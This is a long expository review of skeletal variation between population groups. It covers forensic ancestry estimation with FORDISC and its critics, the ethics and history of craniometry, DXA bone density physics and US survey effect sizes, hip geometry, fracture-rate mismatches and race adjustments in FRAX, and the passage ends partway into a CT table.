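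An 11% share corresponds to a d of about 0.7. If all 19 measurements had that d and were independent, they would classify 94% of skulls correctly. The discriminant analysis classified 97% correctly, which suggests that correlations between the measurements improve classification on balance. The two distances from basion probably contribute to this improvement, because comparing them removes much of the variation in head size and leaves the difference in jaw projection.

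Comparing individual skulls instead of averages shows that populations still overlap. Ousley and colleagues used 14 measurements to match each of Howells's skulls with the most similar other skull. Only 31% of the matches came from the same population, and only 56% came from the same region.

### Limb bones and the pelvis

Published accuracies for the rest of the skeleton vary much more widely. Anthropologists have also studied these bones less, partly because they worried that diet and physical activity shape limb bones enough to hide differences related to ancestry.

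The shaft of the thigh bone bows slightly forward. Since the 1960s, anthropologists have reported that the shaft is, on average, straighter in Black Americans and more strongly bowed in Native Americans. One way to measure this curvature is to lay the bone on a flat surface and find the shaft's greatest height above a straight line between its ends. Anthropologists have also compared groups by the flatness of the upper shaft and the width of the notch between the two rounded ends of the bone at the knee. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* reports that doubtful accuracy and poor agreement between observers limited the forensic use of both curvature and notch width.

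The roof of that notch, the intercondylar shelf, forms a slanting line when seen from the side. The angle between this line and the shaft is the intercondylar shelf angle, which the forensic anthropologist Emily Craig proposed in 1995 as a way to tell Black from White Americans. The shelf is visible as a thin bright line on a side-view X-ray of the knee, so measuring the angle does not require a clean bone. But for this angle alone to classify 90% of people correctly, the two groups would have to differ by a d of about 2.6. Because the shaft bows, the angle also depends on which part of the shaft an observer uses to define its direction.

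Black Americans also have, on average, longer shins relative to their thighs and longer forearms relative to their upper arms than White Americans. Anthropologists express these proportions as ratios, such as shin length as a percentage of thigh length. Cunha and Ubelaker advise against estimating ancestry from any single ratio, because methods that combine many measurements are more accurate. A network could not measure these proportions on a chest or hand X-ray, because neither shows whole limbs.

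Combining many measurements has worked better, although the results depend heavily on the bone and the method. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* collects the main ones:

| Bones | Groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scored traits below the skull, analysed by six methods | Two groups at a time | 53–95% |
| Shape of the sacrum, upper arm bone and fibula | Various | 60–98% |
| Pelvis, shin bone, neck vertebrae and hyoid, in separate studies | Black and White Americans | Up to 98% |
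| Skull and pelvis on CT, with machine learning | Japanese and Western Australians | Up to 97% |

Each of the highest figures is the best result from several bones or methods, so it is probably partly luck. An accuracy of 53% in a comparison of two equally large groups is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The Japanese and Australian scans were made in different countries, so a machine-learning program might also have used differences between scanners to tell the groups apart, unless the researchers removed those differences.

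Even so, a few of these results concern bones that appear on common X-rays, such as the sacrum and the neck vertebrae. One scoring system for the neck records whether the bony spine at the back of each vertebra splits into two tips. On an X-ray taken from the side, the two tips overlap, so a network would have trouble detecting the split. Spiros and Hefner found that combining traits of the skull with traits from below it raised accuracy by nearly 15% over using one region alone, so the two sets of traits carry at least partly different information.

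FORDISC's reference data for limb bones and other bones below the skull cover only Black and White Americans, so the program cannot identify members of any other group from those bones.

### What happens when the right population is missing

Discriminant analysis always finds a closest group, so it will classify even measurements from another species or a soccer ball, as Ousley and colleagues remark. If the true population is missing from the reference data, the posterior probabilities for the included groups still add up to 100%.

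Several teams have tested FORDISC on populations missing from its samples. Douglas Ubelaker and colleagues classified 95 skulls from a Spanish church of the 16th and 17th centuries. The program assigned them to 21 populations, most often Egypt, which the team attributed to the lack of a Spanish sample. Another team expected 42 ancient Nubians to match the Egyptian sample, but some matched samples from Japan, Australia or the Americas. That team concluded that skulls could be sorted only by geographic extremes, if at all.

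Ousley and colleagues dispute that conclusion. Ten of the Nubian skulls had typicality probabilities too low for a confident assignment, and the team had listed two measurements that Howells never took. Two of the three, Jantz and Donna Freid, ran a different set of 237 Nubian skulls through the program using 17 measurements. Of these, 77% were closest to one of the African samples, including 60% that were closest to the Egyptians. That supports the claim that the program usually finds the right region, although it assigned nearly a quarter of the skulls to another continent.

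Marina Elliott and Mark Collard tested FORDISC more systematically in 2009. They classified individuals from five of Howells's populations, first with each individual's own population included in the reference samples and then with it left out. They used all 56 measurements, and also three sets of 10 from the face, braincase and base of the skull. They concluded that FORDISC classified fewer than 1% of individuals correctly.

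Siegel and Ousley (2011), in *The Importance of Testing and Understanding Statistical Methods*, attribute this figure to the scoring. Elliott and Collard had counted an assignment as wrong whenever its posterior probability was below 0.8 or its typicality below 0.01, even if the program had named the right population. With 28 candidate populations, several of them similar, the posterior probability is usually spread over several and seldom reaches 0.8 for any one. Some populations also had fewer skulls than there were measurements (56), which lowered the typicality probabilities. When the true population was missing from the candidates, Elliott and Collard accepted only one substitute. For skulls from Berg in Austria, for example, they counted the Norse sample as correct and the Hungarian sample as wrong.

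Siegel and Ousley repeated the test and counted the closest population as the answer. That answer was correct 18–32% of the time, five to nine times as often as guessing would be. When they left out the true population, the program identified the right region about as often as before, or slightly more often.

Siegel and Ousley's scoring is appropriate for testing whether skull shape follows geography, and it shows clearly that it does. But the corrected figures are not very reassuring for a police force that needs to rely on the answer in a single case. With measurements like these and so many candidate populations, the program named the wrong population at least two times in three. Ousley co-wrote FORDISC and so had an interest in defending it, although anyone can repeat the calculation with Howells's public data.

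Low typicality can indicate that a skull's population is missing from the reference data. *Testing Ancestral Homogeneity of Anatomical Teaching Crania* ran 65 skulls from universities and medical schools through FORDISC, and most matched none of Howells's populations. Bulbeck argues in *Principles underlying the determination of population affinity with craniometric data* that measurements generally can't identify a skull's population directly. They are better at ruling populations out, and even this takes at least 13 measurements.

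### Where the skeletons came from

Reference collections are not random samples of the populations they represent. The two largest in the United States, the Terry and Hamann-Todd collections, consist mostly of unclaimed bodies from early 20th-century St Louis and Cleveland. In 1962 Eugene Giles and Orville Elliot used them to derive the first widely used formulas for classifying skulls by race. Their Native American sample came from a Kentucky site thousands of years old. By the 1980s many anthropologists doubted that such skeletons still represented living Americans, and Jantz and Peer Moore-Jansen built the Forensic Data Bank, which supplies FORDISC's modern samples.

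*Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* lists 2,354 skulls in those modern samples. About half (1,191) are from White Americans, 361 are from Black Americans, 355 from Hispanic Americans and 91 from Native Americans. The Chinese, Guatemalan and Vietnamese samples include no women. A small sample makes a group's average less certain and may miss much of the variation within a broad group such as Native Americans.

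The samples can also give misleading results if the groups differ in something other than ancestry. Ousley and colleagues used 10 measurements to separate White American men born between 1840 and 1890 from those born between 1930 and 1980 with 96% accuracy, because skull form changes over generations. If the White skeletons in a collection were mostly older than the Black ones, a formula's high accuracy could come partly from differences between the periods. This is less of a problem for the comparison of Black and White Americans described earlier, because all of its subjects were born in the 20th century, but differences in birth year or living conditions within that century could still contribute.

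Howells's collection has a different bias. Clever and Jong (2025) report in *Old Bones in New Databases* that Howells looked for populations with a narrow genetic origin. This excludes people of mixed or intermediate ancestry, so the groups look more distinct than people drawn at random from the same continents would. The same selection affects CranID, whose database started from Howells's measurements.

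Clever and Jong traced Howells's Egyptian sample to an excavation in 1906–1907, when a British team removed about 1,800 skulls from a cemetery south of the Giza pyramids. The skulls went to Karl Pearson, a founder of mathematical statistics, who studied skulls to classify races. Pearson assumed that they came from a fairly uniform population and used their spread as a standard for every other human group. Decades later, Howells chose 111 of them in good condition from what he called "the most convenient part of the stacks". Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed the Mahalanobis distance as an improvement on Pearson's measure of racial likeness and used it to compare racial groups and castes in India.

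Some of the data also raise ethical problems. FORDISC's Vietnamese sample consists of Khmer Rouge victims whose remains came from a massacre site, and Clever and Jong think users are probably unaware of this.

Craniometry also has a long record of misuse. In the 1830s and 1840s the American physician Samuel Morton measured the capacity of hundreds of skulls and ranked races by the averages, believing that larger skulls meant greater intelligence. He also claimed that each race had a separate origin. Josiah Nott and George Gliddon developed these ideas further, and defenders of slavery used such work. All three men wrongly treated differences between groups as a ranking. Even an accurate formula for separating two groups by the width of the palate does not measure anyone's abilities.

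### Whether anthropologists should estimate ancestry

In 1992 the anthropologist Norman Sauer asked why, if races do not exist, forensic anthropologists are so good at identifying them. He answered that American racial labels correlate with differences in skulls because Black and White Americans descend mostly from populations on different continents. This correlation can exist without humanity being divided into a few natural types.

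Ousley and colleagues use their measurements to defend the same position. They attribute the separation between Black and White American skulls to different origins followed by little intermarriage. Up to 1970, only about 1% of marriages by Black Americans and 0.1% of those by White Americans were between the two groups, and 16 states still banned such marriages in 1967. Skull measurements also separate northern from southern Japanese, and neighbouring Native American peoples from one another, well. Defining races by distinct skulls would therefore produce a very large number of races, which in their view makes the concept virtually meaningless.

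Alan Goodman called racial identifications from skeletons "depressingly inaccurate", citing four that anthropologists had got wrong. Ousley and colleagues replied that four errors prove little against thousands of correct identifications. They are right that a list of errors gives no error rate, but their own 97% accuracy does not show how often identifications in casework are wrong, because it comes from skulls with all 19 measurements and a choice between only two groups.

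The dispute intensified in 2020, when Jonathan Bethard and Elizabeth DiGangi called on forensic anthropologists to stop estimating ancestry. Their objection would apply even if the method were accurate. In a 2021 follow-up, they and other critics argued that linking social labels to features of bone encourages people to think of race as biological. A related concern is that a racial label might bias the people investigating a death.

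Kyra Stull and colleagues replied in 2021 that forensic anthropologists already consider race far too simple a description of human variation. They argued that skeletal features can still predict a person's probable social race because the two correlate in local populations. On this view, an estimate is useful if it narrows the list of missing people, whatever causes the correlation.

In the same year, Ann Ross and Marin Pilloud proposed replacing ancestry with population affinity. This changes more than the wording if it leads anthropologists to use local reference samples and to report probabilities for specific populations instead of three continental types. John Albanese and colleagues objected in 2022 that the problem lies in how the field thinks about human variation and in its reliance on these collections, so new software, statistics and samples cannot solve it. Clever and Jong agree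 that population affinity still risks producing race by tying measurements to groups.

By 2025 the field had not settled the debate over estimating population affinity. The American standard discourages racial typologies but keeps the estimate, which must use validated methods and suitable reference data. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* describes the estimate as essential for identifying the dead in countries whose records use racial categories, but acknowledges that few practitioners have adopted the term "population affinity". Clever and Jong want the methods and the collections behind them to be comprehensively re-examined.

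Much of the practical disagreement is about whether ancestry estimates help investigators identify people, which can't be determined from the estimates' accuracy on reference skulls. Estimates that are right 90% of the time could speed up most searches but send investigators to the wrong list of missing people in the other 10%. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how often and how quickly investigators identify remains with and without an estimate.

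## Bone density scans of living people

Bone density scans have covered far more people, all of them living, than skeletal collections, which are small and include many people who died long ago. Doctors mostly scan the hip and lower spine to diagnose osteoporosis, a loss of bone that makes fractures more likely. The scans therefore give good estimates of how much groups differ in those bones, but not in the ribs and shoulder blades seen on a chest X-ray.

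### How DXA separates bone from soft tissue

A DXA scanner sends X-rays of two energies through the body. Bone blocks much more of the low-energy beam than of the high-energy beam, mostly because of its calcium. The difference is smaller for soft tissue. With two measurements at each pixel, the scanner can solve for both the mass of bone (b) and the mass of soft tissue (s) along the beam's path, in grams per square centimetre.

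After the logarithm, the totals for the low-energy beam (L) and the high-energy beam (H) are roughly

L = 0.67b + 0.27s

H = 0.22b + 0.18s

These coefficients are rounded values for photons of 40 and 80 kiloelectronvolts. Soft tissue blocks the low-energy beam 1.5 times as strongly as the high-energy beam (0.27/0.18). Multiplying H by 1.5 and subtracting it from L therefore cancels the soft tissue:

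L − 1.5H = 0.34b

A bone density scan measures how much the body attenuates X-rays at a low energy (L) and a high energy (H). Suppose a line through the hip crosses 1 gram of bone and 20 grams of soft tissue per square centimetre. L is then 6.07 and H is 3.82, so L − 1.5H is 0.34. Each gram of bone per square centimetre adds 0.34 to this result and soft tissue adds nothing, so the amount of bone, b, is 1. If the patient had 25 grams of soft tissue instead, L would be 7.42 and H would be 4.72, but L − 1.5H would still be 0.34 and b would still be 1. An ordinary radiograph records only one total per pixel, so nobody can do this subtraction with it.

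The ratio of 1.5 varies with the type of soft tissue and is lower for fat than for muscle, so scanners estimate it from nearby pixels that contain no bone. An uneven layer of fat can still cause an error.

The software then traces the bone's outline, adds up the mineral inside it to get the bone mineral content in grams, and divides that by the bone's projected area in square centimetres to get areal density.

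### Why larger bones appear denser

A cube with side L and volumetric density ρ contains ρL³ grams of mineral and has a projected area of L². Its areal density is therefore ρL, which rises with size even if the material stays the same.

| | Smaller cube | Larger cube | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 3.0 cm | 3.3 cm | 10% |
| Volumetric density | 0.35 g/cm³ | 0.35 g/cm³ | 0% |
| Mineral content | 9.45 g | 12.58 g | 33% |
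| Projected area | 9.00 cm² | 10.89 cm² | 21% |
| Areal density | 1.05 g/cm² | 1.155 g/cm² | 10% |

The cubes' areal densities are typical of an adult's lower spine, where the standard deviation among young White American men is 0.11. The difference of 0.105 between the cubes is therefore almost one standard deviation. If two groups had identical bone tissue but one group's vertebrae were 10% larger in every direction, DXA would show a d of nearly 1 between the groups.

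Researchers sometimes correct for this by dividing mineral content by area to the power of 1.5, which gives 0.35 for both cubes. The correction assumes that a bone's depth increases in proportion to its height and width, which researchers cannot check with DXA.

### Differences in the American national survey

The best source for effect sizes is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which examines representative samples of the US population in mobile clinics. *Lumbar Spine and Proximal Femur Bone Mineral Density, Bone Mineral Content* (Looker, Borrud and Hughes, 2012) reports its scans from 2005–2008, including valid hip scans of 12,593 people aged 8 and over and valid scans of all four vertebrae of the lower spine for 11,636. The clinics used the same model of scanner and checked its calibration daily, so differences between machines are unlikely to explain differences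 between groups.

After adjustment for age and sex, bone density at the femoral neck, the short section between the head and shaft of the thigh bone, was 9–10% higher in Black participants than in White participants. At the spine, the difference was 6%. The table gives the differences in two age groups as d, calculated using the average of the Black and White participants' variances.

| Bone, sex and age | White, mean (SD), g/cm² | Black, mean (SD), g/cm² | People, White/Black | d |
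|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femoral neck, men 20–29 | 0.948 (0.124) | 1.038 (0.157) | 285/160 | 0.64 |
| Femoral neck, women 20–29 | 0.884 (0.113) | 0.962 (0.151) | 262/136 | 0.58 |
| Femoral neck, men 50–59 | 0.832 (0.123) | 0.916 (0.154) | 341/126 | 0.60 |
| Femoral neck, women 50–59 | 0.763 (0.122) | 0.839 (0.135) | 291/134 | 0.59 |
| Spine, men 20–29 | 1.057 (0.110) | 1.124 (0.138) | 281/157 | 0.54 |
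| Spine, women 20–29 | 1.064 (0.106) | 1.118 (0.131) | 236/127 | 0.45 |
| Spine, men 50–59 | 1.053 (0.143) | 1.125 (0.162) | 305/108 | 0.47 |
| Spine, women 50–59 | 0.993 (0.141) | 1.039 (0.132) | 281/131 | 0.34 |

In each decade of age from 20 to 69, d is between 0.45 and 0.72 at the femoral neck and between 0.30 and 0.57 at the spine. A typical value of 0.6 at the neck gives an AUC of 0.66, and someone using neck density to guess between two equally large groups would be right 62% of the time. The difference is real, but this AUC is far below 0.97, a value within the networks' range.

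The Black–White difference at the femoral neck is about as large as the difference between men and women in their twenties (d = 0.58), but much smaller than the effect of age. White women in their seventies averaged 0.676 at the femoral neck, 1.8 standard deviations below White women in their twenties. Bone density therefore reveals even less about a patient's race when the patient's age and sex are unknown.

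The survey did not scan people heavier than 300 pounds or taller than 6 feet 5 inches, because the scanner could not hold them. Invalid hip scans were also more common among Black participants. Both could shift the averages slightly.

Mexican-American adults had about 4% lower density than White adults at the spine but slightly higher density at the femoral neck. If people with dense hips tend to have dense spines, the two measurements together separate these groups better than either does alone. Among men in their forties, for example, d was −0.50 at the spine and 0.03 at the femoral neck. If the two densities had a correlation of 0.6 within each group, D for both sites combined would be 0.64.

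Smaller studies suggest that the Black–White difference is larger in some other bones. *Skeletal Microstructure in Caribbean Hispanic Women* included 134 Black and 94 White women. The difference in density between them was d = 0.93 in the forearm, 0.75 at the femoral neck and 0.47 at the spine. *Determinants of bone mass and bone size* compared 64 Black men with 653 White men, all young and physically active. The difference was d = 0.97 at the heel, with a margin of error of about 0.26, but only 0.17 at the spine.

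The survey did not report Asian participants separately in 2005–2008. *Serum high sensitivity C-reactive protein poorly predicts bone mineral density* (Little-Letsinger, 2023) did so for 954 people, with an average age of 61, whom the survey examined in 2017–2020. In the table, each d is the difference from White participants.

| Group | People | Femoral neck, mean (SD), g/cm² | d | Spine, mean (SD), g/cm² | d | Weight, mean (SD), kg |
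|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 310 | 0.74 (0.14) | – | 1.01 (0.15) | – | 82.5 (19.5) |
| Black | 233 | 0.82 (0.14) | 0.57 | 1.05 (0.17) | 0.25 | 84.4 (21.0) |
| Hispanic | 233 | 0.77 (0.12) | 0.23 | 0.97 (0.15) | −0.27 | 77.7 (16.4) |
| Asian | 151 | 0.72 (0.11) | −0.16 | 0.93 (0.16) | −0.52 | 65.4 (12.8) |

These figures are less reliable than the 2005–2008 figures because they combine men and women, which widens the spread within each group, and because they cover only people with complete records. However, the Black–White difference at the femoral neck is nearly the same in both surveys.

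### Adjusting for weight and height

Heavier people generally have denser bones, partly because their bones carry more load. In Little-Letsinger's sample, weight explained 24% of the variance in femoral neck density, and each extra kilogram was associated with an additional 0.0035 g/cm². One can use this per-kilogram figure to estimate how much of each group difference reflects weight.

Asian participants weighed 17.1 kg less than White participants on average. This weight difference alone predicts a neck density 0.06 lower, but the actual difference was 0.02, so at equal weight the Asian participants would have had slightly denser bone. At the spine, weight accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.08 difference. Black participants weighed 1.9 kg more than White participants, which accounts for less than 0.01 of their 0.08 advantage at the neck. These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of weight,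 because the sample includes both sexes, and men are heavier and have denser bones than women.

Larger American studies found the same pattern. Zengin and colleagues report that among the roughly 200,000 postmenopausal women in the National Osteoporosis Risk Assessment (NORA), Black women had the highest bone density and Asian women had lower density than White women. After adjustment for weight and other risk factors, Black women still had the highest density, but Asian and White women had similar values. In the Study of Women's Health Across the Nation (SWAN), which scanned about 2,300 women in midlife, adjusting for weight also shrank or reversed the differences between White women and Chinese and Japanese American women.

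In Britain, adjusting for body or bone size removed the difference in bone density between South Asian and White women in some studies and reduced it in others. It also reduced the difference between Chinese and White women. In a Manchester study, Afro-Caribbean men still had higher bone density after adjustment.

The Black–White difference is more robust at the hip than at the spine. The hip difference remained after adjustment in both the study of Caribbean Hispanic women and the study of young active men. Among the men, the spine difference was no longer significant after adjustment, but with only 64 Black men, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

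Bone size can't explain the Black–White difference at the femoral neck, because Black participants had narrower necks. The scanner measures a roughly fixed length of the neck, so the projected area mainly reflects width. Looker and colleagues reported an average area of 4.67 cm² (SD 0.39) for Black women in their twenties and 4.85 cm² (SD 0.36) for White women, a d of −0.48. For men of the same age, d was −0.34. A narrower neck is probably also shallower, which would make DXA understate the difference in volumetric density.

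Width and density differ in opposite directions, and together they separate the groups somewhat better than density alone. If the two measurements are uncorrelated within each group, D for women in their twenties is 0.76, which gives an AUC of 0.70.

The pattern in the United States doesn't hold for every population with African ancestry. According to Zengin and colleagues, women in The Gambia had less bone mineral at the spine, hip and forearm than White British women, even after the researchers adjusted for bone and body size. Researchers therefore can't use a label such as "Black" to predict which group has more bone mineral in countries where they haven't measured the difference.

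A biologist who wants to know whether bone tissue differs between groups should adjust density for body size. The unadjusted difference matters for recognising a patient's group from an image, because the image also contains the effects of size. However, body size may be a better cue than density. Asian and White participants in Little-Letsinger's sample differed by a d of 1.04 in weight, far more than in neck density. If weight and density are correlated within groups as they are in the whole sample, adding density to weight raises D only to 1.11.

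### Measuring the shape of the hip

DXA images also show the outline of the hip, so researchers have used them to measure its geometry. The most widely studied measurement is hip axis length. *Radiofrequency echographic multi-spectrometry for the in-vivo assessment of bone strength* defines it as the distance from the base of the greater trochanter, the bony bump on the outer side of the thigh bone, to the inner rim of the pelvis.

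Several groups that have fewer hip fractures than White people also have a shorter hip axis. In the Manchester study, *Ethnic differences in bone geometry between White, Black and South Asian men*, hip axis length averaged 121.9 mm in White men, 117.5 mm in Black men and 116.0 mm in South Asian men. Relative to White men, d was −0.58 for Black men and −0.83 for South Asian men. Some of the difference is due to height, since the South Asian men were 5 cm shorter than the White men. But Zengin and colleagues report that Gambian women had a shorter hip axis than Chinese or White British women even after correction for height.

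*Asian Ethnicity and Femoral Geometry in Atypical Femur Fractures* measured several parts of the thigh bone in Asian and non-Asian patients. Because it selected patients for a fracture study, its averages may not represent Asian or non-Asian people in general.

| Measurement | Asian, mean (SD), mm | Non-Asian, mean (SD), mm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip axis length | 115.7 (11.1) | 123.0 (11.5) | −0.64 |
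| Femoral neck length | 101.6 (10.4) | 108.0 (9.4) | −0.64 |
| Femoral neck width | 34.4 (3.1) | 36.6 (3.6) | −0.66 |
| Femoral head diameter | 49.9 (3.9) | 52.5 (4.1) | −0.64 |
| Shaft thickness | 35.5 (4.5) | 38.1 (4.1) | −0.61 |

The five effect sizes are almost the same, which suggests that they mostly reflect one difference in overall size. If every pair of measurements had a correlation of 0.7, all five together would give a D of only about 0.73.

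A more elaborate method, hip structural analysis, estimates how well the femoral neck resists bending:

1. The software draws a line across the neck and reads the mineral in each pixel along it.
2. It adds up the mineral and divides by an assumed density for solid bone. The result is the cross-sectional area of bone, excluding pores and marrow.
3. It multiplies the bone in each pixel by the square of its distance from the centre and adds up the results. This gives the moment of inertia, which is larger when more of the bone lies far from the centre.
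4. It divides the moment of inertia by the distance from the centre to the outer edge. This gives the section modulus, a measure of bending strength.

The method images the femoral neck from only one direction, so it must estimate the rest of the cross-section. *Hip structural analysis* (Ohnaru, Sone and colleagues, 2013) compared it with CT in 184 postmenopausal Japanese women. At the femoral neck, the two methods correlated at 0.90 for bone area and 0.85 for the average thickness of the outer wall, but only 0.60 for section modulus. If CT were perfectly accurate, that last correlation would mean that DXA shrinks a true d of 1 in section modulus to 0.6.

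### Changsha women and American women

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparisons of reference curves for femoral neck geometric parameters*, compared 4,236 women from Changsha, China, with 7,207 women from an earlier round of the American national survey. They calculated the shape of the femoral neck from its projected area and areal density rather than measuring it directly. For Changsha women in their twenties, for example, the average area was 4.58 cm². Dividing this by the 1.5 cm length of the scanned region gives an outer diameter of 3.05 cm. Multiplying the diameter by the areal density of 0.783 g/cm², then dividing by an assumed density of 1.05 g/cm³, gives 2.27 cm² of bone in cross-section. The calculated wall thickness then depends on how much of this bone is assumed to be in the outer wall.

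The table shows averages over seven age groups. The buckling ratio is the neck's outer radius divided by its wall thickness, so a high value means the wall is thin for the neck's width.

| Measurement | Changsha | White American | Black American | Mexican American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter, cm | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Bone area in cross-section, cm² | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.48 | 2.21 |
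| Wall thickness, cm | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.157 | 0.144 |
| Section modulus, cm³ | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Buckling ratio | 12.7 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

Changsha women's necks were narrower than White American women's, and had less bone and thinner walls. Among women of similar age, the standard deviation of the outer diameter is about 0.20 cm in Changsha and 0.25 cm among White Americans, which gives a d of about 0.84 and an AUC of 0.72. The standard deviations in the paper, 0.07 and 0.09 cm, would imply a d of 2.4 and an AUC of 0.95, but they measure variation among the seven age-group averages, not among individual women.

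The listed measurements are also all derived from area and density, so they can't show any difference in shape that those two numbers don't reflect.

Other features of the comparison make the differences hard to interpret. Li and colleagues excluded women who had diseases or took medicines that affect bone, while the American survey aimed to represent the whole population. This probably made the Changsha women's bones look stronger than a representative sample's would. The comparison also did not adjust for body size, although Changsha women in their twenties weighed only 50.9 kg on average. The gap in section modulus between Changsha and White women widened from about 9% of the Changsha value among women in their thirties to 35% among those in their eighties, but ageing may not explain all of this change. The oldest Changsha women were 10 cm shorter than the youngest, so they may have had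 smaller bones all their lives.

Comparisons of other East Asian women with White women have had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Beijing women had a higher section modulus than White Australians, and Japanese-American women in SWAN had a higher one than White Americans. The evidence that East Asian women have narrower femoral necks is more consistent than the evidence that they have weaker ones.

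### Why fracture rates do not follow density

If density determined fracture risk, groups with denser bones would have fewer fractures, as Black people do. *State of the art in osteoporosis risk assessment and treatment* (Liu, Curtis and colleagues, 2019) cites a British study in which White women had fragility fractures, the kind that follow a minor fall, at 4.7 times the rate of Black women. Among men the ratio was 2.7.

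The difference in density is too small to explain these ratios. Zengin and colleagues cite a figure for older White adults in which each standard deviation lower in density multiplies fracture risk by about 2.6. A difference of 0.6 standard deviations therefore predicts a ratio of about 1.8 between White and Black women. This is only a rough check, because it combines American densities with British fracture rates, but the predicted ratio is far below the observed ones.

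*Racial and ethnic difference in the risk of fractures*, a review of American studies, notes that Asian Americans have fewer fractures than White Americans despite their lower bone density, which would predict more. Liu and colleagues report that hip fracture rates among South Asians in Britain are less than half those of White people.

Many researchers think that hip geometry explains part of the mismatch. One study found that each extra millimetre of hip axis length raised the risk of hip fracture by 4.6% in women and 3.6% in men, after adjustment for age and density. If that is right, the 7.3 mm shorter hip axis of the Asian patients in the fracture study would correspond to a risk about 28% lower in women. That would help explain the mismatch, but it is not enough to halve the rate. The link is also uncertain. Of 26 studies of hip axis length and fracture, 14 found that a longer axis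 went with more hip fractures, 11 found no association and one found the opposite.

Areal density depends on bone size, so it may also understate the strength of small bones. In the American study MrOS, for instance, CT scans showed higher volumetric density at the femoral neck in both Black and Asian men than in White men.

Fracture rates, however, are a poor guide to how much skeletons differ, because they also depend on how often people fall, how they live and how well hospitals record fractures. Li and colleagues note that femoral neck fractures are much less common in Beijing than in Hong Kong or Taiwan, although the populations are closely related. They suggest that living with adult children may protect older people in mainland China from falls. The mismatch between bone density and fracture rates is good evidence that density leaves out something important about fracture risk, but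 some of what it leaves out may lie outside the bones.

Osteoporosis rates can also make modest differences in density look large. *QuickStats* (2021) reports that 6.8% of Black Americans aged 50 and over had osteoporosis in 2017–2018, compared with 12.9% of White Americans. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis when density falls below a fixed cutoff. If density follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a difference of only 0.36 standard deviations between the group averages would produce these percentages, and the corresponding AUC would be 0.60.

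### Race in reference values and fracture calculators

Doctors compare a patient's density with a reference population, and the choice of reference changes the result. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the patient's density is above or below the average for people of the same age and sex. The International Society for Clinical Densitometry (ISCD) recommends in its *Official Positions* that Z-scores be specific to the patient's population where adequate data exist, using self-reported ethnicity. Based on the 2005–2008 survey, a woman in her thirties with a neck density of 0.85 would have a Z-score of 0 (50th percentile) compared with White women and −0.4 (34th percentile) compared with Black women.

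The American versions of FRAX, a calculator that estimates the chance of a fracture within ten years, also adjust for race and ethnicity. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) recommended removing this adjustment. ASBMR's *Task Force Report Identifies Lack of Diversity* advises doctors to consider giving Asian, Black and Hispanic patients a range of risk instead of the calculator's single percentage. *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care* (Kanis, 2024) argues for keeping separate models because a single model would misjudge these patients' risk. It also opposes using the same bone density cutoff to decide treatment for everyone.

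This dispute is mainly about how often people with the same bone density break bones, not how much density differs between groups. Endocrine News' *Breaking Barriers in Bone Health*, for example, notes that Asian American women have fewer hip fractures than White women with the same density. The adjustments in FRAX therefore can't be used to measure skeletal differences, and they may not apply to the same ethnic groups outside the United States. The International Osteoporosis Foundation, which supports keeping the American models, stated in 2024 that American ratios of fracture rates between ethnic groups do not apply in other countries.

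## CT cross-sections of the forearm, leg and hip

Unlike DXA, CT can distinguish a wide bone from a dense one, because it measures the volumetric density of each small block of tissue (voxel). It also measures the bone's width, the thickness of its dense outer wall (the cortex) and the spongy lattice of struts and plates (trabeculae) inside.

Peripheral quantitative CT (pQCT) takes slices of the forearm or lower leg with voxels typically about half a millimetre wide. These are small enough to measure the cortex of a long bone's shaft, which is several millimetres thick, but too coarse for trabeculae. High-resolution pQCT (HR-pQCT) can image trabeculae because its voxels measure 0.082 mm in first-generation machines and 0.061 mm in second-generation ones. Both methods work only on the limbs (Durdin, Parsons and colleagues, 2020, *Ethnic Differences in Bone Microarchitecture*). For the hip,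 researchers use a hospital CT scanner, which has coarser voxels and gives a higher radiation dose.

Individual trabeculae are hard to measure even with HR-pQCT. According to Zengin and colleagues, first-generation machines counted trabeculae directly but only estimated their thickness. Those estimates are often 0.06–0.08 mm, less than the width of a voxel, while second-generation machines give about 0.25 mm. Comparisons between groups are therefore meaningful only when all the groups were scanned on the same type of machine.

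### How width affects strength

The cross-sectional moment of inertia, I, which hip structural analysis also estimates, measures a bone's resistance to bending:

I = ∫ y² dA

Here dA is a small patch of bone and y is its distance from the line through the centre about which the bone bends. For a round tube with outer radius R and inner radius r, the formula becomes

I = π(R⁴ − r⁴)/4

The table compares three tubes about the size of a shin bone.

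| Tube | Outer radius, mm | Wall, mm | Bone area, mm² | I, mm⁴ | Change in I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 6.0 | 339 | 15,268 | – |
| B: same bone, 5% wider | 12.6 | 5.5 | 339 | 17,772 | +16% |
| C: same width, 7% more bone inside | 12.0 | 6.6 | 362 | 15,635 | +2% |

Tube B has a thinner wall than tube A, but it is 16% stiffer and its bending strength (section modulus) is 11% higher. Tube C contains more bone than either, but the extra bone adds almost no stiffness or strength because it lies near the centre.

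### The Manchester study

*Ethnic differences in bone geometry between White, Black and South Asian men*, the Manchester study that measured hip axis length, also measured the forearm and shin with pQCT. It included 235 White, 44 Black and 64 South Asian men aged 40 or over. The White men came from a random sample of local doctors' registers, and the analysis used data from their second visit, a median of 4.3 years after the first. The team recruited the Black men, of Afro-Caribbean descent, and the South Asian men, of Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Indian descent, through community centres and local media. The men reported their own ethnicity, and three of their four grandparents had to share it.

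The scanner took two slices each of the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side, and the tibia, or shin bone. One was near the wrist or ankle, at 4% of the limb's length, where the bone is mostly spongy. The other was through the shaft, at 50% of the forearm's length and 38% of the shin's, where the bone is a tube of cortex around marrow. The table gives unadjusted averages for the shafts, with standard deviations in brackets. Each d is the difference from White men. Group sizes vary slightly between measurements.

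| Measurement | White | Black | South Asian | d, Black | d, South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
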